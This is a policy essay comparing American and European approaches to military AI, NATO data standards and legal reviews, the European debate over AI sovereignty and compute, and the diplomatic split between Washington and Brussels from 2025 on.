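Britain comes closest to the American tone. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 calls Russia an immediate and pressing threat and China a "sophisticated and persistent challenge". Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) describes "tempo dominance", the idea that the side that learns and adapts fastest wins, as running through the review. Hegseth's "speed wins" is much the same idea, but the British version does not depend on who the opponent is.

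The review proposes a Digital Targeting Web, which an official told Janes would use AI to manage a secure data system connecting any sensor to a full range of weapons. If a drone spotted an enemy launcher, for instance, the system could pass the target to whichever ship, aircraft or artillery battery was best placed to hit it. The official said the idea drew on lessons from Ukraine and Gaza.

In 2026 the UK defence ministry created a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. The UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* calls for an "urgent and decisive step change" and lists intelligence fusion, which combines reports from many sources into one picture, first among the taskforce's four areas of work. According to its *DIP Four Page Summary*, which outlines the new Defence Investment Plan, the taskforce and Project FRONTIER will share £200 million. The plan also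 puts AI into fighter aircraft, the navy and the army's targeting systems. The government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces* (2026) also promises to prioritise "sovereign British AI".

France also talks about competition, but in terms of rank. When Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, announced a defence AI agency in 2024, he wanted France to be first in Europe and among the top three in the world in military AI. The French strategic review of July 2025 covers China but focuses mainly on Russia and the possibility of a major war in Europe by 2030. In 2019 Florence Parly, Lecornu's predecessor, said that France would refuse to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine.

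Germany's 2023 National Security Strategy describes China as a partner, competitor and systemic rival, and Russia as the most serious threat to peace in the Euro-Atlantic area. German work on military AI is now closely tied to Ukraine. Euronews (2026) presents an agreement between Berlin and Kyiv as the latest of many European deals to build AI into weapons and decision-making systems. ICDS's *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026) notes that Munich has become a centre for young companies that make AI-powered drones and military software. The parties that formed the German government in 2021 rejected lethal weapons entirely outside human control, which left room for AI in weapons that a person controls.

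*AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), an overview by the law firm CMS, lists the typical uses: processing satellite images, analysing drone footage, detecting cyber threats and supporting logistics. None of these requires AGI, and much of the image and logistics work does not need a frontier model either.

The newest models can find and exploit software flaws better than most human specialists, and cyber defence is where some Europeans sound most like Americans. Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber issues, told Politico before the Ankara summit that allies have access to every capability their adversaries have, provided they move first. Her reasoning is close to the race framing, although an Estonian diplomat would probably think of Russia before China.

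### A joint operation under different rules

Most allied texts on AI discuss interoperability. AI makes interoperability a legal problem as well as a technical one.

Suppose an American and a Dutch brigade are defending neighbouring parts of Lithuania. Both have radars and drones, and the Americans also have an AI program that picks out likely missile launchers. Dutch military lawyers have not cleared this program for use.

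The brigades first have to share what their sensors detect. *NATO's digital arsenal*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), explains why this is difficult. NATO's secure data link, Link 16, dates from a time when computers could not handle raw sensor data. Each radar therefore shares only the targets it has identified, called tracks, and discards any echo it cannot confidently identify. If a small drone causes a faint echo on both the Dutch and the American radar, each system may delete its echo as clutter, even though the two together would have revealed the drone.

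A modern command system can combine the raw echoes only if both brigades record times and positions in the same format, describe the data in the same way, and have a network fast enough to carry it. Engineers can meet these requirements if governments agree on the standards.

The American program searches the combined data and marks a lorry in a wood as a probable launcher. The American commander can act on this after the checks American rules require, but the Dutch commander is not allowed to treat the mark as a sufficient reason to fire. The Netherlands, like most European allies, is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 obliges it to review the legality of any new weapon or method of warfare. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. In this example, the Dutch lawyers apply Article 36 to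 targeting software and could not complete their review because the manufacturer would not release its test results.

The joint headquarters has to plan around this difference. It could assign the Americans all targets that only the program has found. Or a Dutch analyst could study the drone footage and identify the launcher independently, and the Dutch could then fire on the analyst's judgement. But the check might take several minutes, and the launcher may have driven away by then.

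The headquarters also needs to know whether the Americans may use Dutch radar data for a strike that a Dutch commander could not have ordered. The Dutch government might allow this for shooting down missiles but not for strikes near a town. Governments have long put such restrictions, known as caveats, on the troops they send to NATO operations, and with AI they may need caveats for data as well.

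All these arrangements fail if the network passes on the lorry as an ordinary track, because the Dutch officer then cannot tell that an uncleared program identified it. The message has to record which program and version identified the lorry, and whether a person has confirmed the identification. NATO asks in its digital strategy for standard labels on shared data, and these could carry this information. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, argues that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation. Relying on a target whose label had been lost would be one such error.

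If the Americans replace their model every month, the Dutch lawyers may finish reviewing a version that nobody uses any more. They could review only the changes, but it is hard to tell what has changed in a new frontier model without testing it again. Frequent updates by one army therefore make extra work for the other, even if both have signed the same principles.

The Dutch case is invented, but one country's law has already restricted the use of another's weapons through software. Britain and France supplied Ukraine with Storm Shadow and SCALP cruise missiles. According to ECFR, American arms export rules covered the software and data for planning the missiles' missions, so Ukraine needed Washington's approval and at first could not use them against targets inside Russia.

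### Why NATO talks about standards

If each pair of NATO's 32 member countries had to work out its own way of exchanging data, the alliance would need 496 sets of arrangements, and a software change in one country could disrupt 31 of them. With a common standard, each country only has to connect its systems to that standard, which saves more work as the alliance grows.

NATO also has little else to offer its members on AI. The *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* acknowledges that countries develop their military capabilities almost entirely on their own. NATO cannot make the German defence ministry buy a particular model. Even the *Alliance Digital Strategy* is only advice to national governments until a country joins the shared network for a NATO-led operation, when it becomes mandatory.

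NATO members also agree more easily on technical standards than on which countries threaten them. An Estonian official who worries about Russia can approve the same data format as an American official who worries about China. NATO's vocabulary is technical because its 32 member governments remove whatever they dispute.

But choosing a standard can be highly political, because whoever controls it has some control over everyone who uses it. ECFR cites the Government Reference Architecture, new American software for operating drones from different manufacturers. It is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages the updates, and European manufacturers say they cannot see the code for substantial parts of it. European forces that adopted it in its current form would be unable to fully check what it does on their drones. ECFR proposes code that all participating governments can inspect,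 under an independent multinational authority. The claim about hidden code comes from interviews at two European drone makers with a commercial interest in the matter, but a ministry could easily check it by asking for the code.

If Europeans reject American standards and build their own, their systems may not work with American ones. Bego warns that national efforts at self-reliance could produce incompatible technology. GLOBSEC sees a similar danger between NATO and the EU, and considers "unmanaged decoupling" worse than open competition between their approaches.

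### The Estonian argument

*Europeanising NATO*, a November 2026 ICDS brief by Eglit, Jermalavičius and Põder, goes further and argues that competition with China led Washington to cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. It cites NSPM-11 and Hegseth's strategy as evidence. According to the brief, the United States increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europe does not value speed for its own sake and considers how to integrate AI safely, transparently and accountably.

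They then ask what this means for a NATO in which Europeans do more of the fighting. Forces now need AI to coordinate "kinetic and non-kinetic effects", such as timing a missile strike to arrive just after a cyberattack has blinded the enemy's radar. The United States dominates both the military use of AI and the industry that makes it. They argue that European allies must therefore be able to use military AI, especially advanced models, without the United States. To achieve this, they want Europeans to deploy military AI faster, coherently and safely, and to build an entire European AI ecosystem.

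The claim about Washington is too strong for NSPM-11, which keeps the substance of four of NATO's six principles. The claim is better supported by Hegseth's strategy.

However, their conclusion doesn't depend on the claim. If European forces had to fight without American help, they would need AI that worked without it, even if Washington had kept all of NATO's principles. The disagreement over rules matters more if the Americans stay, because the two sides would then have to run joint operations like the one in Lithuania.

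Europeans may not need an entire AI ecosystem of their own. Much military work does not require the best model available, and an army can run a foreign model on its own computers. How much Europe would have to build depends on which tasks such a model could not handle and what Europe would lose if the supplier stopped updating it.

### Does responsible use hide slow adoption?

A sceptic could argue that European governments talk about principles because they have little AI in service. A government in that position gives up almost nothing by promising to use AI carefully, and it looks better describing itself as responsible than admitting it is late.

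European forces have a problem with speed. ICDS calls AI adoption across European NATO countries uneven, and warns in *The Neo-Prime Time* that Europe risks falling behind. *NATO in the Technopolar World* (2026), from the Turkish think tank SETA, finds that some members have mature AI strategies and advanced digital capabilities while others depend on foreign models and infrastructure. It ranks this gap among the greatest challenges to NATO's cohesion.

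Ukraine's command system, Delta, connects sensors, weapons and units across all the country's armed forces, regardless of who made the equipment. In the EU, even the army and air force of a single country often use different command systems that exchange little data. ECFR concludes that, apart from Ukraine, no country comes close to the United States in integrating its forces digitally.

Defence purchasing can be slow. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that Britain's defence ministry used to take an average of 6.5 years to award a contract worth more than £20 million. NATO is also slow. In 2026 an official said that the alliance planned to award its first innovation badges by September, more than a year after its leaders had approved them. UK Defence Journal suspects that NATO's own institutions may be the hardest to speed up.

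So the sceptic is right about the delay, but responsible use is much less likely to explain it. The British average covered large defence contracts in general, so concerns about AI can hardly have been the cause. Chatham House also blames money, saying Britain "raided the future to pay for the past" when it cut digital projects to fund older equipment programmes that were still running. In April 2026 the ministry introduced a three-month procedure for buying AI and other software, which directly addresses the slow purchasing.

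The best evidence for the sceptic comes from a report by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, quoted in Breaking Defense (2025). They call the burden of complying with Europe's many and often conflicting regulations "incredibly high". They add that NATO members disagree about what counts as a "sovereign" cloud, which delays purchases and makes interoperability harder. Rules can clearly slow adoption, but Jarnecki and Sylvia are writing about cloud services, and NATO's six principles add no legal obligations of their own.

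Adoption also varies by task. Laura Bruun of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI told Euronews that European militaries have used AI for personnel, logistics and maintenance for about ten years. If they are more hesitant to use it in weapons, the reason may be legal caution, or simple tools may just have been ready first.

The American record is the strongest argument against the sceptic who thinks AI principles hold back military use. A European minister can use the principles as an excuse for a late project, but the Pentagon had AI principles before NATO did, and the United States still went further than any other ally in putting military AI to use.

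## What do allies mean by AI sovereignty?

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argues that Europe can't risk depending on others "for the technologies that keep our hospitals running" (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). A hospital that reads X-rays with AI depends on the company that trained the model, the data centre that runs it and the makers of the chips inside the data centre.

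Politicians who call for AI sovereignty may want a frontier laboratory of their own, compute in their own country, the ability to run a model without its maker's permission, or an asset that other countries need.

### Owning a frontier laboratory

Britain hosts much of Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. France has Mistral, the best-known European model company, which is well behind the American leaders.

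Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, writes about AI policy for countries outside the United States and China. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, he estimated that catching up would cost about $500 billion over four years, shared among several allies. He expects the cost to rise by roughly $100 billion with every six months of delay. The project would need about three million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips.

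Leicht thinks America's richer allies could afford this together, but he doubts that any government would pay for a model with no clear customers. The project would also need American chips and, at least at the start, American coding agents, which already do much of the work in the leading labs. The US government could withhold both, so Europe would still depend on the United States while building a model meant to end that dependence.

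He therefore expects the project won't happen, but he considers it the only safe choice for a government convinced that the frontier matters greatly. Any other strategy is a bet, for instance that cheaper models will stay close behind the best ones. *AI Preparedness*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, includes the idea as a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution named after the physics laboratory near Geneva, but only among its long-term options.

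### Compute at home

The EU's largest plans concern data centres and chips. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States about 80 per cent, according to *Europe 2031*, a scenario that a group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published in June 2026. Its *Compute Forecast* cites estimates of 6 to 7 per cent for Europe in early 2025, so Europe's share has been shrinking.

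The Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025 to raise €200 billion for AI. Of this, €20 billion is for up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each for training very large models. Five would have about half a million chips, a sixth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. *Europe 2031* dismisses the €200 billion as mostly repackaged money and hoped-for private investment.

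The Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026 goes further. It contains two proposed laws, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector. The laws need the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments. The first, the Chips Act 2.0, would support chip design and manufacturing and limit permit times to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). The second, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, according to Chandler's *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0* (2026).

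The Commission's figures are €120 billion more for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of these are "mobilisation targets", meaning money the Commission hopes to attract rather than money it has.

Tripling capacity may not preserve Europe's share of the world's AI compute. *Europe 2031* projects that chip makers will supply about 373 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide between 2026 and 2031. Europe would have to install nearly 19 gigawatts of that to stay at 5 per cent.

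Canada and Britain have smaller programmes. Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in December 2024, set aside C$2 billion for public supercomputers, private data centres and help for Canadian firms to buy computing time. Britain is also expanding its public supercomputers, but it applies the word "sovereign" more to companies. In 2025 it gave a new Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million, mainly to build up British AI firms and secure the country a stake in frontier AI, though neither this sum nor Canada's would be enough to buy a frontier laboratory.

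A data centre on European soil isn't necessarily under European control. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, the Belgian writer Jo Caudron argues that American systems remain subject to American law wherever they are. He cites the Cloud Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and concludes that Washington could switch the systems off. These laws cover access to data, so they don't quite prove his point. But the June 2026 access order, which rested on export-control law, did make an American company withdraw its models.

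Who owns a data centre matters as much as where it is. If an American company runs a data centre in Spain, Spanish courts and inspectors have authority over the building, but the company's staff in Seattle may still control the software. A European operator would remove that problem but would probably still buy its chips from Nvidia, which is also American.

### Running a model under one's own control

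A user of a closed model such as Claude or Gemini sends each question to the provider's servers, and the provider can cut off access. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then download and run the model, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

This is by far the cheapest kind of sovereignty. A ministry needs a model's weights, enough chips to run them and staff who know how. It can choose a foreign model or a European one, such as Kolibri, a German-English reasoning model that the German company Aleph Alpha released in October 2026 (Hoeijmakers, 2026, *Kolibri and Europe's Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem*).

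Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Running one offline keeps the data in the country, but the model could still have hidden flaws, which an intelligence service would have to test for. A ministry that downloaded a model in 2026 could use it indefinitely, but to stay current it would need someone to continue publishing better ones.

### Holding assets that others need

A country can also try to make itself too useful to cut off. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj summarizes such a proposal, which Judith Dada published in *The Economist* after the June 2026 access order. Allies would pool Dutch chip-making machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese semiconductor equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise. Each asset is vulnerable to pressure on its own, but together they might be enough to bargain for access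 to American models.

Chatham House advises countries to look for such niches, invest in one or two of them, and trade specialized capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute.

Such leverage makes a cut-off less likely, but it wouldn't help the hospital if one happened anyway, whereas a downloaded model would keep working. However, leverage can secure access to the newest models, which a downloaded copy can't.

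### Two intelligence services and Palantir

The clearest practical cases involve software other than frontier models. The American company Palantir sells programs that combine scattered records so analysts can search them for connections. France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, has used them for years.

On 16 June 2026, four days after the access order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the DGSI would switch from Palantir to the French company ChapsVision. Zeta quotes him as saying that France must not depend on partners "capable of turning off the access tap". ChapsVision's platform, ArgonOS, handles text, images, video and audio, according to Theatrum Belli's *La DGSI quitte Palantir pour ChapsVision et sa plateforme ArgonOS*. Lecornu also announced €655 million for AI through 2030 and an assistant for state employees that runs on Mistral's models, according to Großwald's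 *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction*.

The access order can explain the timing, but the wish to replace Palantir was much older. In a parliamentary question, the left-wing deputy Saintoul (2026) recalled that the DGSI's director had spoken in 2018 of developing a French or European alternative. The agency invited bids for a replacement in 2022 but then renewed Palantir's contract, and it did so again at the end of 2025, for three years.

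The DGSI has not yet dropped Palantir. NDTV reports that the company called its contract "fully in force", and that Lecornu's office said the American tools would stay until ChapsVision's were integrated. This will probably take several years, according to CNA's *France's DGSI intelligence agency plans multi-year transition from Palantir*. Replacing Palantir will have taken France around a decade, even with money, a domestic supplier and a long-standing wish to leave.

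The German case is less clear. In May 2026, German media reported that the domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, had also chosen ArgonOS over Palantir. They claimed the agency wanted to send a signal against dependence on American suppliers, according to Heise's *Digital Sovereignty*. The agency's president, Sinan Selen, had earlier said he wanted less of that dependence, according to TechCentral.ie's *German intelligence service opts for French Palantir alternative* (2026). But an interior ministry spokesperson told DW that there was "no focus on a particular manufacturer" (*German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software*, 2026).

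The government has never confirmed the purchase. In July it refused to do so even in a classified answer to parliament, because naming products would reveal what the agency can do (Bundestag, *Softwareankauf durch das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz*, 2026). It also declined to rule out buying from Palantir in future. The German Marshall Fund commentary *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the BfV "changed vendors", but the reports describe only a choice between two suppliers, not the removal of one already in use.

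The members of parliament had asked who would maintain and update ArgonOS, and from where, but got no answer. The question matters for sovereignty because a supplier that has to send updates can stop sending them. If the reports are right, Germany has chosen to depend on a company in another country. German officials presumably trust Paris more than Washington, so for them "sovereign" can mean European instead of German.

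A sovereign system can be as intrusive as a foreign one. Clara Bünger, one of the members who asked, told DW that the real problem is an intelligence agency automatically merging and scanning huge amounts of data, not where the software comes from.

### Build compute or leave the race?

*Europe 2031* appeared on 11 June 2026, the day before the access order, and was soon widely discussed in Brussels. In the story, criminals obtain a powerful open-weight model in 2027, just after Germany and France propose a law requiring European-only AI for critical public services. The organizations that end up paying ransoms are those that had already switched to weaker European systems. In 2029 the United States begins to ration frontier AI by country and halves the supply of American compute to most of Europe. By the end, as The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* recounts,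 Washington demands control of the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and threatens to cut off Europe's compute if it refuses.

The argument doesn't depend on these events. If most work comes to require AI, a region short of AI will fall behind in nearly everything, and a shortage is the worst time to start building data centres. The group therefore wants tens of gigawatts of compute built quickly in Europe. American companies would help build it under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to their models in return. The group also recommends a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, more flexible labour markets, investment in robotics and a hopeful account of what AI could do for society.

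Caudron replies that Europe should leave this race and compete instead to get the most use out of AI. He compares a frontier model to a Ferrari in Paris, which is superb on a racetrack but of little help to someone planning the city's transport. Last year's best model can still do most of what offices and public services need. If he is right, Europe can have most of the benefits without the expense of the race, and can avoid the dependence on American technology that a rush to build would create.

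He overstates the disagreement somewhat. The *Europe 2031* group doubts that Europe can still compete in large language models and, like him, wants faster adoption. Their actual disagreement is over compute and access to the newest models.

Caudron's plan requires more compute than he suggests. If millions of Europeans used open-weight models on European machines every day, Europe would have to build a lot of data centres, even if none of them trained a frontier model.

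Caudron is probably right that translation and paperwork don't require the newest AI models, but he is probably wrong about cyber defence. If a hospital's security staff have only last year's model, they may miss a flaw that attackers find with this year's. Caudron also argues that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order. That may be true of the most extreme uses, but the access order shows that a government can apply milder pressure at little risk.

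### Leverage or vassalage?

Leicht agrees with Caudron more than his $500 billion estimate suggests. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Middle powers here are countries with considerable influence but no frontier AI industry to match America's or China's. Unlike Caudron, Leicht thinks they need the best models for this. In *Import Imperatives*, he recommends that they import the best models through several deals and keep less capable sovereign models in reserve.

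He would tie European industry into the American supply chain to keep the imports coming. If an AI model designs a cancer drug, someone still has to test it and build the plant that makes it, and Europeans are good at such work. America would build the models and Europe would supply the factories and industrial data, so each would need the other. In a later essay he proposed joint ventures between American laboratories and European manufacturers, through which allies could "gain leverage over America's AI industry".

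The economist Cristina Caffarra quotes this passage to attack it. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) describes the plan as more dependency, "moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026) adds that whoever has more bargaining power gets the larger share of the profit, that bargaining power depends on one's alternatives, and that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable.

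For example, suppose a German machine maker and an American laboratory can earn €100 million a year together. The machine maker would earn €70 million with another model, and the laboratory would earn €20 million with another customer. If they split the €10 million gain from working together equally, each gets €5 million more than its alternative, so the machine maker receives €75 million and the laboratory €25 million.

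Five years later, the machine maker has built every process around that one model. Switching would be so disruptive that the value of the machine maker's alternative has fallen to €10 million. The gain from working together is now €70 million, and the same equal split gives the machine maker €45 million and the laboratory €55 million. The two still earn the same total, but the laboratory can demand new terms.

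Leicht would answer that the laboratory becomes dependent too. If it had no other customer, its alternative would be worth nothing and the machine maker's share would recover to €55 million, still well below what it had at the start. But a laboratory with hundreds of industrial customers wouldn't be in that position. Caffarra notes that app stores need apps, but there are two big stores and two million apps.

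Caffarra is more convincing about what happens after integration, and Reed concedes in the summary of the interview that the United States would still hold more leverage. Caffarra wants Europe to build its own stack, from compute to applications. That is a good alternative only if its models are good enough for the factory. If they aren't, refusing the American offer would spare the machine maker a bad deal but leave it with worse machines.

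### Selective sovereignty

Several writers would rather decide case by case where to seek sovereignty. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2026) looks for a middle course between total technological sovereignty, which she considers an illusion, and accepting vassalage. The German Marshall Fund commentary expects a similar mix in practice, with home-grown systems for national security data and American technology for most commercial users. CSDS's *The AI Storm* (2026), by Antonio Calcara, proposes prioritizing Europe's industrial strengths while gradually reducing its dependence in other areas.

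Limiting sovereignty to critical systems saves money, because a government can protect the system that guides its air defences without paying for a European version of every office tool. But it is hard to decide which systems are critical. Von der Leyen's statement covers hospitals, energy grids and secure services, which already make up a large part of a modern state, and industries seeking subsidies will claim to be critical too.

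A usable test of sovereignty would be how much harm a cut-off would do before the user could switch to an alternative. By that test, the ability to switch is valuable in itself. Germany's police modernization programme, P20, plans to combine separate data analysis modules, some bought and some developed in-house, rather than rely on a single product. If the modules prove separable, the police could replace a foreign one without replacing the rest.

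### What would settle the argument?

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the choice should depend on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-source or other cheap ones.

If the gap stays small, Caudron is right that Europe can do without the newest models, and Caffarra is right that it has an alternative to the American offer. If the gap is large and grows quickly, *Europe 2031* and Leicht are right that Europe needs access. Caffarra's warning about the terms of that access would then be more serious, because European firms would have nothing comparable to switch to.

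Leicht explains why speed matters. If a new material takes 24 months to reach the production line, it hardly matters that an American firm discovered it three months before a European one. But if AI also shortens those 24 months, the American firm can test its product, improve it and start again while the European firm is still catching up, so its lead grows.

The gap currently seems to depend on the task. The German Marshall Fund commentary reports that the best Chinese models do most of what Claude Fable 5 does but are unlikely to soon match Mythos 5, which is better at finding software flaws. This supports Caudron's view for most office work and the *Europe 2031* group's view for cyber defence, so a selective approach makes sense for now. That could change if American laboratories learned to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing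 their models' weights.

The dispute between Leicht and Caffarra also depends on how hard it is for a factory to replace a model it has adopted. Manufacturers could test this before signing a long-term contract by running one production line on a competitor's model for a few weeks and counting the failures.

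## How did the two sides move apart from 2025 on?

In April 2024, American and European ministers met in Leuven, Belgium, for the sixth session of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC), then the main forum for technology talks between Washington and Brussels. USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) lists the US Secretaries of State and Commerce among the chairs. That November, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, in San Francisco.

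Two years later the TTC had stopped meeting and the network had dropped the word "safety" from its name. The United States had also refused to sign two declarations on AI that most of its European allies supported. Most of this happened in the twelve months after February 2025.

### Paris, February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris three weeks after Trump took office. It followed the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, but the French had already replaced "safety" with "action" in the title.

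Fifty-eight countries signed the final statement, including Canada, China and all 27 members of the EU (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They promised to make AI ethical, trustworthy and "sustainable for people and the planet", to avoid concentrated markets, and to begin a global dialogue on AI governance through the United Nations. They praised the earlier summits' work on safety, but the only specific danger they discussed in that passage was the risk to reliable information. They did not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, two of the main worries at Bletchley.

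The United States did not sign and declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. But Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit leaves little doubt about the general objection. In the transcript published as Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he says he has come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He makes four points: American AI will remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers.

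Vance then criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its GDPR, which protects personal data. He said America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He also said, as quoted in The Spectator's *Read*, that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance also said in the speech that America wanted to work with every country present, and he asked "our European friends" in particular to look at AI with optimism. He warned that cheap technology from authoritarian states would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", according to DW. So he was asking Europeans to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones and to regulate the American ones less.

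President Macron agreed with some of this in his closing address, which he gave after Vance had left. DW reports that he too called for less red tape, but said that trustworthy AI needed regulation.

Soon afterwards, Washington threatened tariffs over European digital taxes, fines and other rules it considered discriminatory. According to the think tank CEPA, the EU alternated between threatening to retaliate and suggesting it might weaken its rules.

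### Britain's refusal

Britain, which had started the summits, also refused to sign the Paris declaration. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it and thought it avoided harder questions about national security. If Vance's speech is a fair guide to the American reasons, Washington, by contrast, thought the text contained too much governance.

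The British complaint about security has some basis, since the summit statement contains almost nothing on the subject. A few days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Britain had also signed separate agreements in Paris on cybersecurity and sustainability, so it did not boycott the summit.

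Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the declaration the UK government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street added that the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security". Vance also used the word "opportunity", but Downing Street denied that it was following Washington (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025).

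### Two action plans and a chip deal

In April 2025 the European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, three months before the American plan. *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* (Chhangani and Kumar, 2025) compared the two and found broadly similar goals. Both sides want to build up their own AI industries, spread AI through the economy and manage its risks.

The Commission plans publicly supported "AI factories", shared data, better training and a more unified European market, and keeps the AI Act's binding rules, while the White House wants to remove regulation and let private companies lead. Chhangani and Kumar also note that the EU plan contains few references to China, while Washington presents AI largely as a two-way race with China.

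The difference over regulation is older than the Trump administration. American presidents of both parties have preferred voluntary frameworks to comprehensive laws, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, while Biden was still in office. In 2025, Washington began publicly opposing European rules and threatening to retaliate against them.

Trump was at first more generous to Europe on chips than Biden had been. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that capped advanced chip imports for many European countries. The European Commission objected and called for a secure transatlantic supply chain. Trump repealed the rule, and the EU committed to buying $40 billion of American chips as part of a trade agreement.

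This purchase can fit the EU's plans for sovereignty, since new European data centres would need American chips anyway. But it also shows that the focus of transatlantic agreements had shifted from how to govern AI, which ministers had discussed in Leuven, to sales.

### The National Security Strategy on Europe

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (December 2025) lists five core US interests in the world. One is that American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should "drive the world forward".

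The 2025 US National Security Strategy warns of "civilizational erasure" in Europe and says the EU and other transnational bodies undermine political liberty and national sovereignty. It calls for Europe to abandon its "failed focus on regulatory suffocation" and for American policy to cultivate resistance to Europe's current course "within European nations".

Most of this concerns migration, free speech and birth rates, and none of it is specifically about AI. It still matters for AI because the EU writes most of Europe's technology rules, and an American government that thinks the EU has too much power is unlikely to treat it as an equal partner in writing shared rules.

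Trump also offers possible rewards, including "technology sharing", to countries that take more responsibility for security in their regions and align their export controls with America's. A European minister could reasonably conclude that access to American technology would depend on cooperation on these policies as well as on price.

Although parts of the strategy are hostile to Europe, Trump also calls Europe "strategically and culturally vital" in it and says America needs a strong Europe to help it compete. He wants Europeans to take primary responsibility for their own defence and to open their markets to American goods and services. In other words, he wants Europe to be more independent in defence but not in technology. European governments that increasingly rely on AI for defence will find it hard to become more independent in defence while still depending on American technology.

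Rebecca Lissner of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked in the Biden White House, warns against reading the strategy as a guide to what Washington will do next. She considers it important as a first picture of the United States as an "illiberal superpower", and advises European allies to take notice. Her caution is sensible, since officials often ignore such documents. But on European regulation, the strategy was consistent with what the administration had already been saying, since Vance had made much the same complaints ten months earlier.

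### Military AI in Spain

In February 2026 Spain hosted the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña. American diplomats had used the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, to launch their own Political Declaration. This time the United States did not plan to lead the discussions, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

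The governments negotiated a non-binding text with 20 principles. The signatories affirm that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and they support clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and operator training. They also encourage each other to share information about national oversight where security allows.

At the REAIM summit, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the joint declaration on military AI on the day (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters, 2026). Britain, Canada, France and Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. Washington had endorsed the documents of both earlier summits, which more than 50 and more than 60 countries respectively had supported, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a Singapore research institute.

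The best explanation for the missing American signature is that the new administration had different priorities. Less than a month before the summit, Hegseth had told the Pentagon that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". Washington may also have disliked how specific the text was. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. This explains some of the other missing signatures, but it is a weak explanation for the American one, because the United States had itself promised testing, training and oversight by senior officials in the Political Declaration. The negotiators in Spain had also left out human control over nuclear weapons, which nuclear powers would have resisted.

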